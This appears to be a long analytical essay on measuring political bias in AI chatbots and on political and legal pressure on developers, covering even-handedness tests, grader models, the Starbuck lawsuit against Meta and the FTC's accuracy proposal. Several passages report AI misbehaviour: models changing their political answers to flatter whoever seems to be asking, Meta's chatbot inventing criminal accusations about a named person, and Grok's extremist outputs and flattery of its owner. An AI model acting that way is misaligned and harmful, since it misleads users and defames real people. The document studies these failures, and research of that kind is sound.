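All paired tests assume that the two halves of a pair deserve similar treatment. That is reasonable for two speeches about rent control, but less so for some of the Center's pairs. The evidence for veganism and the carnivore diet may not be equally good. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Marjorie Taylor Greene have different records, so accurate accounts of their faults could differ in length and severity. When asked how bad socialism is and how bad capitalism is, the model should take both questions equally seriously, but it need not find equal harm. A judge that requires matching criticism would make the same mistake as a platform that suspends equal numbers of users from each party.

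Anthropic's criterion has a milder version of this problem, because its grader checks for similar strength of evidence on both sides. On most of the topics it covers, people disagree about values, and a good advocate can find decent evidence for either position. But on a question with a settled answer, a model could meet the criterion only by overstating the weaker case or understating the stronger one.

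Rewarding the midpoint also assumes that the truth or the fair position lies halfway between a left-wing answer and a right-wing one. The midpoint depends on how strongly each version is slanted. If the left-wing version were mild and the right-wing one extreme, the halfway point would be on the right. Phan and colleagues tested four models for writing the two versions and rejected GPT-5.5, whose left-wing and right-wing versions were nearly indistinguishable on more than half the topics. They also concede that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus position, and suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on policy. Their list of slanting techniques includes false balance, which an automatic preference for the middle could encourage.

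A model can also treat two requests alike and still favor one side when it has to choose between policies. The Center gave models pairs of policy proposals from a list of 136 and made them pick one from each pair. It then placed the models on a scale with American politicians, whose preferences another AI model had simulated. The simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and the simulated Donald Trump +9.7, with negative numbers on the Democratic side.

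| Model (May 2026) | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | Tone | Policy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 82% | 20.9% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 98% | 61.5% | −5.0 |

GPT-5.5 made policy choices much like the simulated Biden's, but it gave comparable help to both sides in 90% of Anthropic's pairs. Of these models, Grok 4.3 was closest to zero in its policy choices but by far the least even-handed. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, because the positions depend on which politicians the researchers included and how well the other model imitated them. Even so, the results make it hard to treat "political bias" as a single quantity.

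Few people force a chatbot to pick between two bills, so for most users the help they get matters more than the policy a model would choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to choose so often that the Center left it out of the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their own models to show similar reluctance to take sides on contested questions, though a critic might call Gemini's refusals evasive.

### Who the model thinks is asking

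A test result also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the asker said about themselves. They collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, all of which have newer successors. Most of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans.

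On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the six models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time when the asker gave no identity. The researchers then added one sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, to 14–43%, so all six were now closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker was a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%.

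The rightward shift was about eight times the leftward one on the researchers' main measure, which compares the whole pattern of a model's answers with each party's. That ratio doesn't show that models' tendency to please conservatives is eight times as strong, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions out of four has little room to move further left. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right for the conservative, which fits this explanation.

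The models may instead have taken the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but they have evidence that it doesn't explain all of it. They asked the models to say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving their own. When no identity was stated, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. Asked to describe the likely asker, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. The ordinary test may therefore partly measure how a model answers someone it takes for a liberal academic.

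That idea better explains how easily the answers move than why they start on the left. If the models leaned left mainly because their answers were tailored to an imagined academic, the answers should have become much more conservative for an "ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey. On the 30 most partisan questions, those two askers moved the answers right by about 0.03 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. A student doing civics homework made no difference. The lean without any stated identity seems to be real, as Törnberg and Schimmel themselves say, but it doesn't reliably predict the answers a user who has mentioned their politics will get.

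A user's stated identity and stated opinion can affect a model differently. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy dispute and asked for comment. Some prompts also included a description of the user's political type, a first-person argument, or both. Some models shifted more in response to the identity and others more in response to the argument, and a model's response to one did not reliably predict its response to the other. When a prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. A developer that tested only identities could therefore miss a model that gives way to arguments.

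### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

Many claims that chatbots lean left rest on the Political Compass, a 62-statement online quiz that places people on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the quiz to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model they sampled 300 set-ups that varied, among other things, the language, the instructions, the order of the options and whether the answers had letters or numbers.

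On average, most models still scored on the left and towards the libertarian end, so a single prompt does not explain the lean. But details with no political content changed the scores. Changing the language often shifted a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points, with no simple divide between widely used and less common languages. Letting a model write out its thoughts before choosing an option also changed its position. That matters for complaints because users usually read a model's prose and don't see which option it would choose on a test.

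A model's answering habits can also give it a political position on the quiz. A model that always chose the first option, "Strongly Disagree", would score +4.36 on the social axis, which is well into the authoritarian range. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements in the quiz that express right-wing views and 20 that express left-wing ones, so a model that tends to agree with everything will score further to the right.

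A score near the centre is just as easy to misread. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre in every condition, but Debevc and colleagues found that its answers to individual statements leaned left and right equally often, as random answers would. Its score reflected an inability to do the task rather than moderate views. The largest Gemma model chose the left-leaning side on 71% of the economic statements. When the researchers told it to act as a centrist, its use of the strongest options fell from 61% of economic statements to 21%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left. The instruction made its opinions milder without changing most of them, so a chatbot may still lean to one side after a company has told it to be neutral.

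### Whether one model can grade another

Grader models are cheap and consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they sound because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

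The graders' disagreements are more informative than the average. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts in which the graders differed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 passed some pairs in which one answer said little more than that the issue was complex, and some in which one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude failed both kinds. The state senator's complaint is about this sort of difference, so a developer could confirm it with one grader and dismiss it with the other.

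The Center for AI Safety rescored its results with four judges. Its own trained model came first every time, but the order of the commercial models below it changed with the judge, although Phan and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds whichever judge they use. Among the six commercial models that all four judges scored, GPT-5.5 had the highest average when it was the judge and came fourth under each of the others. This makes second place unreliable, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 favours itself, since the gaps were often less than a percentage point, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked its own answers last.

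The panel of three graders that Fu and colleagues used agreed strongly on which models leaned further left or right to begin with. The graders agreed less on how much the models moved when a user stated both an identity and an opinion, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. A complaint that a chatbot changes its slant for different users is therefore harder for a grader to confirm than a complaint about its usual lean.

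None of these studies can show whether a grader shares the slant it is supposed to detect. Two models trained on similar text might both rate a left-wing phrase as neutral and agree perfectly. To rule that out, a developer would need people from different parties to score a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Companies that grade themselves

Developers also have a motive to find their models fair. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, notes that Anthropic publicised its result as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI and Anthropic each used one of their own models to grade their models.

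Anthropic's 2025 results put Google's and xAI's models slightly ahead of Claude, so they don't look like crude self-promotion. The company released its prompts and grading instructions, and the Center for AI Safety reran the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, level with GPT-5.5 and a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions, which is too little for an outsider to repeat its test.

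An outside grader removes only part of the conflict of interest, because the company still chooses the subjects, decides what counts as bias and can train its models towards that definition. Anthropic says it has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A rising score is partly evidence that such training has improved the model's behaviour. But once a model scores 99%, the test can reveal little more, and any remaining slant is likely to be in areas the company didn't test.

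Independent researchers have interests too. The Center for AI Safety was promoting a training method, and the model it trained scored highest on a test the Center had designed. The model's result on Anthropic's test is more convincing because the Center did not design that test. An advocacy group's test deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's, and can earn the same credit if the group publishes its prompts, every answer and its scoring rules.

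### Complaints the tests can and cannot confirm

Paired prompts are a good way to test the senator's complaint. A developer can give the chatbot her two requests many times, vary the wording, and count how often each side gets the weaker speech. The method works equally well for complaints that a chatbot will joke about only one party or attaches warnings to only one side's arguments. But a company can't answer her with its average score, because a model that treats 98% of pairs evenly may still treat the two sides unevenly on rent control.

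The way to settle a complaint about a factual error is to check the fact. The Media Research Center said that ChatGPT had misreported which party voted down a funding bill. Someone would have to look up the vote to check this, because none of the three tests would have caught such an error reliably. A model could write two equally polished speeches with equally serious errors and get full marks for even-handedness.

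When someone complains about the answer to an open question, there may be no opposite request whose answer can be compared with it. OpenAI's test can flag an answer that leaves out one side, and ratings by ordinary users can show whether people from both parties find it slanted. Neither can establish that the missing side should have been included. That depends on whether the question is about values or has a settled answer, and an automated grader can misjudge this as easily as a person can.

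All three company and non-profit tests score one reply to one message, mostly about American politics. A model could pass them and still change its answers after a user mentions voting Republican, or after twenty messages of argument. Checking complaints about such changes requires tests that vary what the user reveals and continue for several turns. Checking a complaint from a party in India or Britain requires new topics, because a pair that makes sense in American politics may have no equivalent there.

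A test score can't show that a company biased its chatbot on purpose, because the test measures only the chatbot's answers. Someone who alleges intent needs internal records or testimony.

The most common complaint, that a chatbot "leans left", is too vague for any of these tools to check. In May 2026 it was true of GPT-5.5 if it meant the policies the model chose when forced to pick, but mostly false if it meant unequal help with political writing. The person complaining has to say which they mean, and preferably supply the prompts, before a developer can check the complaint.

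## Whether pressure has changed what AI models say

A test can show that a chatbot's answers have changed since last month, but not why. At Facebook, employees wrote down their reasons for erasing penalties and dropping ranking updates, and some of those messages later leaked. For AI companies, the record is mostly letters, lawsuits, government orders and settlements. These show what someone demanded, what power they had and sometimes what the company promised, but rarely whether the model's answers changed afterward.

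Answers saved before and after a demand would show whether they changed around that time, but not why. Developers update their models often and for many reasons, so an answer can change soon after a complaint without the complaint having caused it.

### Missouri's letters about the presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Trump last when ranking five recent presidents on antisemitism. He called this a misleading answer to "a straightforward historical question". He argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as sources of unbiased facts, so a slanted answer could be a deceptive business practice under Missouri law.

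Platformer reports that Bailey's formal demand was for "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Training a model consists largely of choosing which text and which answers to favour, so the request could cover almost everything a developer has written about its model.

*Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, lists the evidence in Bailey's letter to OpenAI. Trump moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, his administration brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and he has Jewish relatives. A chatbot that left all of this out of an answer about Trump and antisemitism would be omitting evidence in his favour. Bailey claimed the ranking was "objectively" wrong, but this evidence doesn't show that. The order depends on how much weight someone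 gives to policy towards Israel, to a president's own words and to what happened to American Jews during his term. A chatbot could reasonably have declined to rank the presidents and described each one's record instead.

The legal threat was weak. Genevieve Lakier, who teaches First Amendment law at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general can't use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how a company's products rank the president. In 2024 the Supreme Court sided unanimously with the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called Bailey's claim "performatively ridiculous", but pointed out that such letters can work without a victory in court, because an official who obtains a company's emails can publish the embarrassing ones and demand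 a change of policy. She said the Republican congressman Jim Jordan has done this for years. In March 2025 he subpoenaed 16 technology companies for evidence that the Biden administration pressed them to censor their AI products.

FIRE reports that no lawsuit followed Bailey's letter. It asserts that the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its outputs, but gives no example of a revised answer. When Platformer asked OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta about the letters, they declined to comment or didn't reply, which they could have done whether they had ignored Bailey or obeyed him.

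Even a new ranking would have been weak evidence, since a chatbot that ranked Trump higher in August might simply have been a newer model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about five times a year. If four companies each updated their chatbots that often, at random times, the chance that at least one of them released an update in the 30 days after the letters would be about 80%.

Bailey had not written to xAI when Platformer published its column, although Grok had just been calling itself "MechaHitler" and advocating violence. That omission was strange if his concern was antisemitism in chatbots.

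### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, had a much better complaint. In August 2024, while he was criticising the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, one of its dealerships posted a screenshot of what Meta's chatbot said about him. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports his claim that the chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol. He was in Tennessee that day. When he questioned the chatbot himself, it also claimed that he denied the Holocaust and had pleaded guilty to a crime, though he says he has never been arrested or charged.

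Starbuck asked Meta to retract the statements, find the cause, add safeguards and tell users what it was doing. He sued in Delaware in April 2025 for more than $5 million, alleging that Meta let the falsehoods continue for months and then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, apologised publicly, called the situation "unacceptable" and admitted that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

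This case is unusual because there is good evidence that a complaint changed a chatbot's answers. Kaplan confirmed that Meta had put a fix in place, and Starbuck's lawsuit describes it. The fix was crude, because removing a person's name stops a chatbot from writing true things about him as well as false ones. Starbuck said it didn't even stop the false ones, since Meta AI still showed his name in news stories and users could then ask for more. Still, he was right about the error and Meta acted before he sued, so the fix wasn't capitulation.

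His legal threat was also more credible than Bailey's. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini there was "no fundamental reason" why a court couldn't hold an AI company liable for defamation. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes would not necessarily protect the company if the chatbot accused a named person of a crime.

Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that, under the settlement, Starbuck would become a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team. He would advise it on political bias as well as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. He described his role as "a voice for conservatives".

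Neither Starbuck nor Meta published evidence that the chatbot made more false accusations about conservatives than about liberals. Meta could have tested this by asking it about several hundred activists from each side and counting the false accusations. If the chatbot had invented crimes for 3% of each group, its error about Starbuck would have been serious but not political. Instead, Starbuck, a conservative campaigner, gained a say in how Meta deals with bias, and Fox Business mentions no matching role for any liberal.

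Meta can reply that it already thought its models had a slant. In a blog post in April 2025, the month Starbuck sued, it wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics because of the training data available online. It said it wanted its model, Llama, to be able to explain both sides. A company with that aim might want a conservative adviser even if nobody had sued it.

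In the joint statement announcing the settlement, Meta and Starbuck said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy and in reducing political bias since it began talking to him. Both parties had reasons to agree on that sentence, and the statement gives no figures and doesn't identify any political answer that changed. The lawsuit clearly won Starbuck the consulting job, but it isn't known what he did in that job or whether Meta applied any of his advice to the model.

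### The order on "woke AI"

The federal government can also put pressure on developers as a customer. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the models that federal agencies buy. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two advocacy groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quotes the ideas that the order singles out: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". All five are usually associated with the left, so the list gives vendors more reason to look for left-wing slant in their models than for right-wing slant.

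The three groups oppose the administration's wider AI policy, but they accept that this order "may well be permissible", because a government can generally choose what it buys. The order also advises the government to be "hesitant" about regulating models in the private market. That limit is less reassuring if a company sells the same model to agencies and the public, since a change made to win a contract would affect both.

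The order also lets vendors comply without changing any of a model's answers. They can be open about the model's ideological judgements by disclosing its existing system prompt.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their political bias tests in the autumn after the order. The order may have given them a reason to publicise their results, but the timing doesn't show that it changed their models. Anthropic began training its models for even-handedness more than a year before the order.

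### The FTC's theory of deception

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat some political steering as consumer fraud, in products sold to anyone. It concerns companies that distort their AI systems' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). A December 2025 executive order had told the agency to write a statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said public comments would help the agency write a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

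The argument starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under a test the FTC has used since the 1980s, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The argument also relies on a claim, quoted by Sayyed (2026) in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, that AI companies have told customers their systems try to give "the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. On this argument, a company that then secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim has misled its customers.

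PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes how the FTC supports this claim. The agency quotes advertisements that call Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Claude "safe, accurate, and secure". It also cites a Forbes column's figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers. Its main example of deception is a developer that, without telling users, trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

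Ordinary hallucinations don't count, because they come from the limits of the technology rather than a hidden aim. A company may also pursue aims other than accuracy if it tells people clearly. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice must be more prominent and lasting the further a model departs from what users expect.

In simple cases the theory is sound. Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as even-handed but secretly instructs it to write weak speeches against rent control. A state senator who asks it for a speech against rent control does not get what the company advertised. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, who want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, agree that deception law may apply when a company secretly designs its product to differ from its description.

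The proposal could also be used against companies that give in to pressure. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington, lists changing outputs "in response to political or public pressure" among the conduct that worries the agency. If Google had quietly moved Trump up its ranking after Bailey's letter, that could have counted as deceptive. So could an undisclosed change made to please the FTC.

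Much of the proposal instead concerns state laws against discrimination by automated systems, and it names a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC argues that developers might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for unequal results between groups, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception. In April 2026 xAI sued over an earlier version of the Colorado law, and the Justice Department joined the case. A federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing that version, and the legislature replaced it in May. The dispute has little to do with how chatbots discuss politics. The new law covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending and similar matters, and according to the three groups' filing, it expressly excludes systems not intended for such uses.

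### The objections to the proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF first object to the idea that a model has a natural, accurate state that a developer steers it away from. A base model is of little use as an assistant until post-training, which requires someone to choose which answers are better. They argue that "accurate" can describe a single statement but not a model's behaviour as a whole. They are right about questions such as the death penalty, which have no single accurate answer. The objection is weaker against the FTC's own example, because a model that deliberately altered a historical fact would be inaccurate by anyone's standard.

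They also point out that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect. The advertisements it quotes promise different things, such as "truth-seeking" and "safe" AI, and customers can choose between products on that basis. The FTC could easily fill this gap by asking a sample of users what they think a chatbot is designed to do, and whether a particular undisclosed instruction would have changed their decision to use it.

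ACLU (2026) raises a broader, constitutional objection, comparing a developer's decisions about what a model should say with an editor's decisions about what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression and said the government may not interfere with private speech to make it more balanced. The ACLU concludes that the FTC can't use consumer law to act against ideological unfairness in a model's answers.

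The FTC could reply that it objects only to the broken promise, and that a company is free to build a slanted model if it says so. The three groups' filing has a good answer, which is that the usual remedy for a false claim about a product is to stop making it. The FTC instead proposes that the company either redesign the model to fit the agency's reading of the claim or prominently disclose that it puts other aims ahead of accuracy. A newspaper that had once advertised itself as truthful would not accept such a choice from a federal agency.

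It is still uncertain how far these precedents protect chatbots. FIRE notes that judges in lawsuits against the companion service Character.AI have been asked to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. If the courts decide that it isn't, the comparison with newspapers will be much weaker.

The groups also object that the FTC's examples are one-sided. Its warnings about correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'" describe faults that conservatives see in liberals. Conservatives have reason to take seriously the filing's warning that a later commission could use the same power to punish a model for its answers on climate science or vaccines. The groups also doubt that the current administration can judge accuracy, citing the White House's claim that the 2020 election was rigged. That is a fair point about this administration, but the objection would apply even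 to careful and honest officials, because they would still be judging speech about themselves.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, concentrates on the state laws. It argues that a company can't deceive reasonable consumers by obeying the law, because they expect companies to obey it. It cites a poll from a coalition of civil-rights groups in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. The ACLU adds that refusing someone a job or a loan is conduct, which governments can regulate, and that rules against discrimination can make a system more accurate. Its example is a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

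Both groups also deny that an agency can override state law by publishing a policy statement. EPIC notes that attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI have failed, and it accuses the FTC of trying to get the same result without a vote. Sayyed thinks the FTC undermines its claim that state and federal law conflict when it concedes that disclosure can prevent deception. A company that adjusts its model to obey Colorado's law, and tells its users so, need not break either law.

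### A proposal that can work without becoming final

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The public comment period had closed on July 31. Even a final version would only tell companies how the agency reads existing law, without creating new legal duties, and a court could disagree with that reading.

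A company might still change its model, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF quote the FTC's admission that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". They call the proposal "textbook jawboning" because they expect developers who can't tell where the line is to avoid anything near it. They don't report a model that has changed because of the proposal.

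The first effects are likely to be on companies' paperwork. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that companies consider whether their public claims about accuracy match the aims they train for, and whether they properly document decisions about steering. Both practices are useful whatever one thinks of the proposal, and a company can adopt them without changing its models' answers.

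The three groups would prefer a narrower kind of openness. They think courts might uphold a law requiring developers to publish their system prompts, because the text already exists and the company wouldn't have to describe its own values. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts. Publishing prompts would also expose some kinds of capitulation, though not changes made through training. For example, anyone could see a new line about a politician appear a week after he complained.

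### Grok, Anthropic and whom the government chooses to pursue

In the filing, the groups also predict that the FTC would target companies according to their politics, and they compare xAI with Anthropic. They list three episodes in which Grok's answers changed in ways users had no reason to expect: the "MechaHitler" answers of July 2025, the unprompted talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, and an update after which Grok praised Musk extravagantly. They say that neither the FTC nor any other part of the Trump administration has investigated or acted against xAI over these episodes.

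If xAI deliberately made a "truth-seeking" chatbot flatter its owner, that would be a very clear example of what the FTC says it wants to stop. But the filing attributes the changes to "Elon Musk and/or others at his company", which leaves open who asked for what. A company can also change a prompt for one purpose and get results that nobody wanted. Unlike Bailey and Starbuck, an owner can order a change directly, without threatening anyone, so outsiders may see the new answers but no letter or lawsuit that explains them.

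The government treated Anthropic very differently. In February 2026 Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The groups blame this partly on a perception that Anthropic leans left. But in his post, Trump complained that the company was trying to make the military obey its terms of service. That dispute is about how the government may use a model, not about slanted answers. The order shows how much business a developer can lose by angering a president, but it isn't evidence that Claude's political answers caused the quarrel or changed because of it.

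One part of the comparison is unfair. The groups note that the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million shortly after the "MechaHitler" episode. Platformer reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also won contracts with the same ceiling. The episode evidently didn't stop xAI from getting its contract, but the award doesn't show that the government preferred xAI to its competitors.

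### Public concessions and unseen changes

In these cases, there is more evidence that companies changed what they do and publish than that their models' political answers changed. Meta gave Starbuck a consulting job. Lawyers advised developers to keep better records of how they steer their models. The clearest change in a chatbot's answers after a complaint was the removal of Starbuck's name, which was a response to a true complaint about false statements. Nobody has shown that Bailey's letters or the FTC's proposal changed any model's political answers.

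That doesn't mean such changes are rare. A company that hires a critic usually wants people to know, because the announcement helps satisfy him, but a company that edits a system prompt to satisfy an official has every reason to keep quiet. Concessions about process can also change a model's answers later. If a consultant persuades a company to count a certain kind of answer as biased, its graders will start marking that answer down, and the next model will give it less often. An outsider comparing the two models would have no way to connect the difference to a lawsuit settled a year earlier.

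Government disclosures could provide more of the evidence. FIRE's proposed SMART Act would require federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation. It would not have covered Bailey, who was a state official, but FIRE wants states to pass similar laws. Disclosure would show who asked for what and when, but developers would still have to say what they changed in response.

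## How to audit a bias claim step by step

In 2018 Facebook hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, to look into complaints that it was biased against conservatives. He and colleagues at the law firm Covington & Burling interviewed about 133 conservative politicians, organisations and individuals. *Covington Interim Report*, the eight-page report Facebook released in August 2019, sorts the complaints into six groups, covering how Facebook ranked posts, what its rules banned, how staff enforced those rules, what adverts it allowed, how it policed them, and the politics of its workforce. The report has no figures on how often Facebook removed or demoted posts from either side, so it can't show whether conservatives got worse treatment.

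Some of the complaints were testable. Several interviewees believed that Facebook's News Feed change of January 2018 had cut the reach of conservative news more than that of liberal news, though engineers had reportedly reworked the change to spare conservative sites. Facebook had the traffic figures for both kinds of news, but Kyl recorded the belief without checking it.

Kyl's choice of interviewees also ruled out any estimate of how common bad treatment was. He told a conservative news site that his team had picked people who had criticised Facebook or who, they figured, "probably would if we asked" (Bluey 2019, *Jon Kyl Spoke to 133 Conservatives About Facebook Bias*). That was a sensible way to collect complaints, and it was also sensible to give more weight to those with documented examples. Kyl also gave more weight to complaints that matched what other interviewees said, which is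 less sensible when the interviewees share their politics and news sources.

Facebook still changed some policies. It had banned adverts that showed medical tubes attached to a body, which had led it to reject anti-abortion groups' pictures of premature babies. It now banned such pictures only if they showed visible pain, distress, blood or bruising. It also hired staff to deal with outside groups, including some staff specifically for right-of-centre groups. Clegg (2019), in *An Update on Senator Kyl’s Review of Potential Anti-Conservative Bias*, conceded that Facebook's rule on tubes had been "applied unevenly in the past", so that complaint was probably at least partly right. He didn't say how unevenly, or which groups it had disadvantaged. Kyl recalled Facebook telling him that it would review its policies closely even where it thought a complaint had no merit, because perceptions were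 part of the problem.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called the exercise "a smokescreen disguised as a solution". In his office's statement (2019), he said that a real audit would give a trusted third party access to Facebook's algorithm, key documents and moderation protocols, and that Facebook should publish the results. From the left, MediaJustice, a racial-justice group, objected that the report "provides no evidence of actual bias". Kyl replied that Facebook had hired him to find out what conservatives thought, not to determine whether their complaints were valid. That is a fair defence of Kyl, but Facebook could have commissioned the audit that Hawley described. The Washington Times (2019) quotes Brent Bozell, then president of the Media Research Center, complaining that the report "fails to admit fault or wrongdoing". The report had no basis for admitting or denying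 fault, because the inquiry had not tested the complaints.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook was already working with civil-rights groups on a longer review, which Murphy and Cacace (2020) describe in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*. The two-year review also began with complainants, in this case more than 100 civil-rights organisations. Facebook assigned three staff full time and more than 15 others part time to help Laura Murphy, a civil-liberties advocate, and Megan Cacace, a civil-rights lawyer. Murphy and Cacace also watched content reviewers at work.

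The most useful evidence in Murphy and Cacace's 2019 progress report concerned people who said that Facebook had deleted their posts for hate speech when the posts condemned it. An investigation of sample posts that Facebook had wrongly removed and later restored found that the reviewers' screen sometimes did not show a caption next to its photo, so a reviewer could see a racist picture and miss the words denouncing it. Facebook promised to change the display, add a reminder and rewrite the training. Someone who lost such a post might reasonably have blamed a prejudiced reviewer, and interviews with users would not have revealed the problem with the screen.

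However, the audit could not compare how Facebook treated different groups. Civil-rights groups said that hatred of Muslims was especially common on the platform, but Facebook didn't record which group a hateful post attacked, so nobody could check whether it missed more hate against some groups than others. Facebook reported removing about 4.7 million pieces of content linked to organised hate in early 2020, but Murphy and Cacace said they couldn't interpret the number without knowing how much such content remained. They also lacked full details of Facebook's trial programmes for finding bias in its own AI.

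The civil-rights auditors were also advocates who pressed Facebook to take down posts by Trump and called its refusal "devastating", so a conservative has as much reason to question their neutrality as a liberal has to question Kyl's. It is also hard to attribute the results to the audit alone. Facebook dropped a vague exception for humour from its hate-speech rules because the auditors recommended it, but it limited how advertisers could target housing, job and credit adverts as part of a settlement of several lawsuits. Sandberg (2020) wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* that Facebook was the first social media company to agree to such an audit, and that the civil-rights community had encouraged it to do so. Republicans in Congress had similarly pressed Facebook before it hired Kyl.

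### Rewriting the complaint

Neither review tested whether one political side got worse treatment. Researchers and companies have tried most of the steps such a test would need, but separately. Combining them into one procedure for handling a complaint is still a proposal.

The auditor should first restate the complaint as a claim that evidence could disprove. The state senator said that the company had rigged its chatbot against her party. A testable version is that the chatbot more often writes the weaker speech for opponents of rent control than for supporters. The auditor should ask her whether this is what she meant, because otherwise the developer could pick a version that is easy to refute. Facebook's approval rates for Trending Topics, for instance, covered only subjects that had reached its reviewers. Her charge that someone rigged the chatbot on purpose needs a separate inquiry.

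Next, the auditor should decide whether the request concerns a settled fact, disputed evidence or a choice between values, because this determines what fair treatment would be. For example, a model should help equally with speeches for and against rent control, but it should say that vaccines don't cause autism whichever answer the user asks it to confirm. The auditor has to decide this before seeing any results, to avoid choosing a category that excuses a gap in how the model treated the two sides.

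The auditor can then try to reproduce the complaint. This requires the senator's exact words, the date, the model's version and the whole conversation, since an earlier message may have affected the answer. Each attempt should start in a fresh session with no saved memory, and twenty attempts are much better than one. Because models adapt to the person asking, the auditor should repeat the request with no stated identity, with the senator's politics and with the opposite politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers also shifted when the asker claimed to be a researcher at a conservative or progressive think tank, though less than when the asker stated a party. Claiming to be a university researcher made almost no difference.

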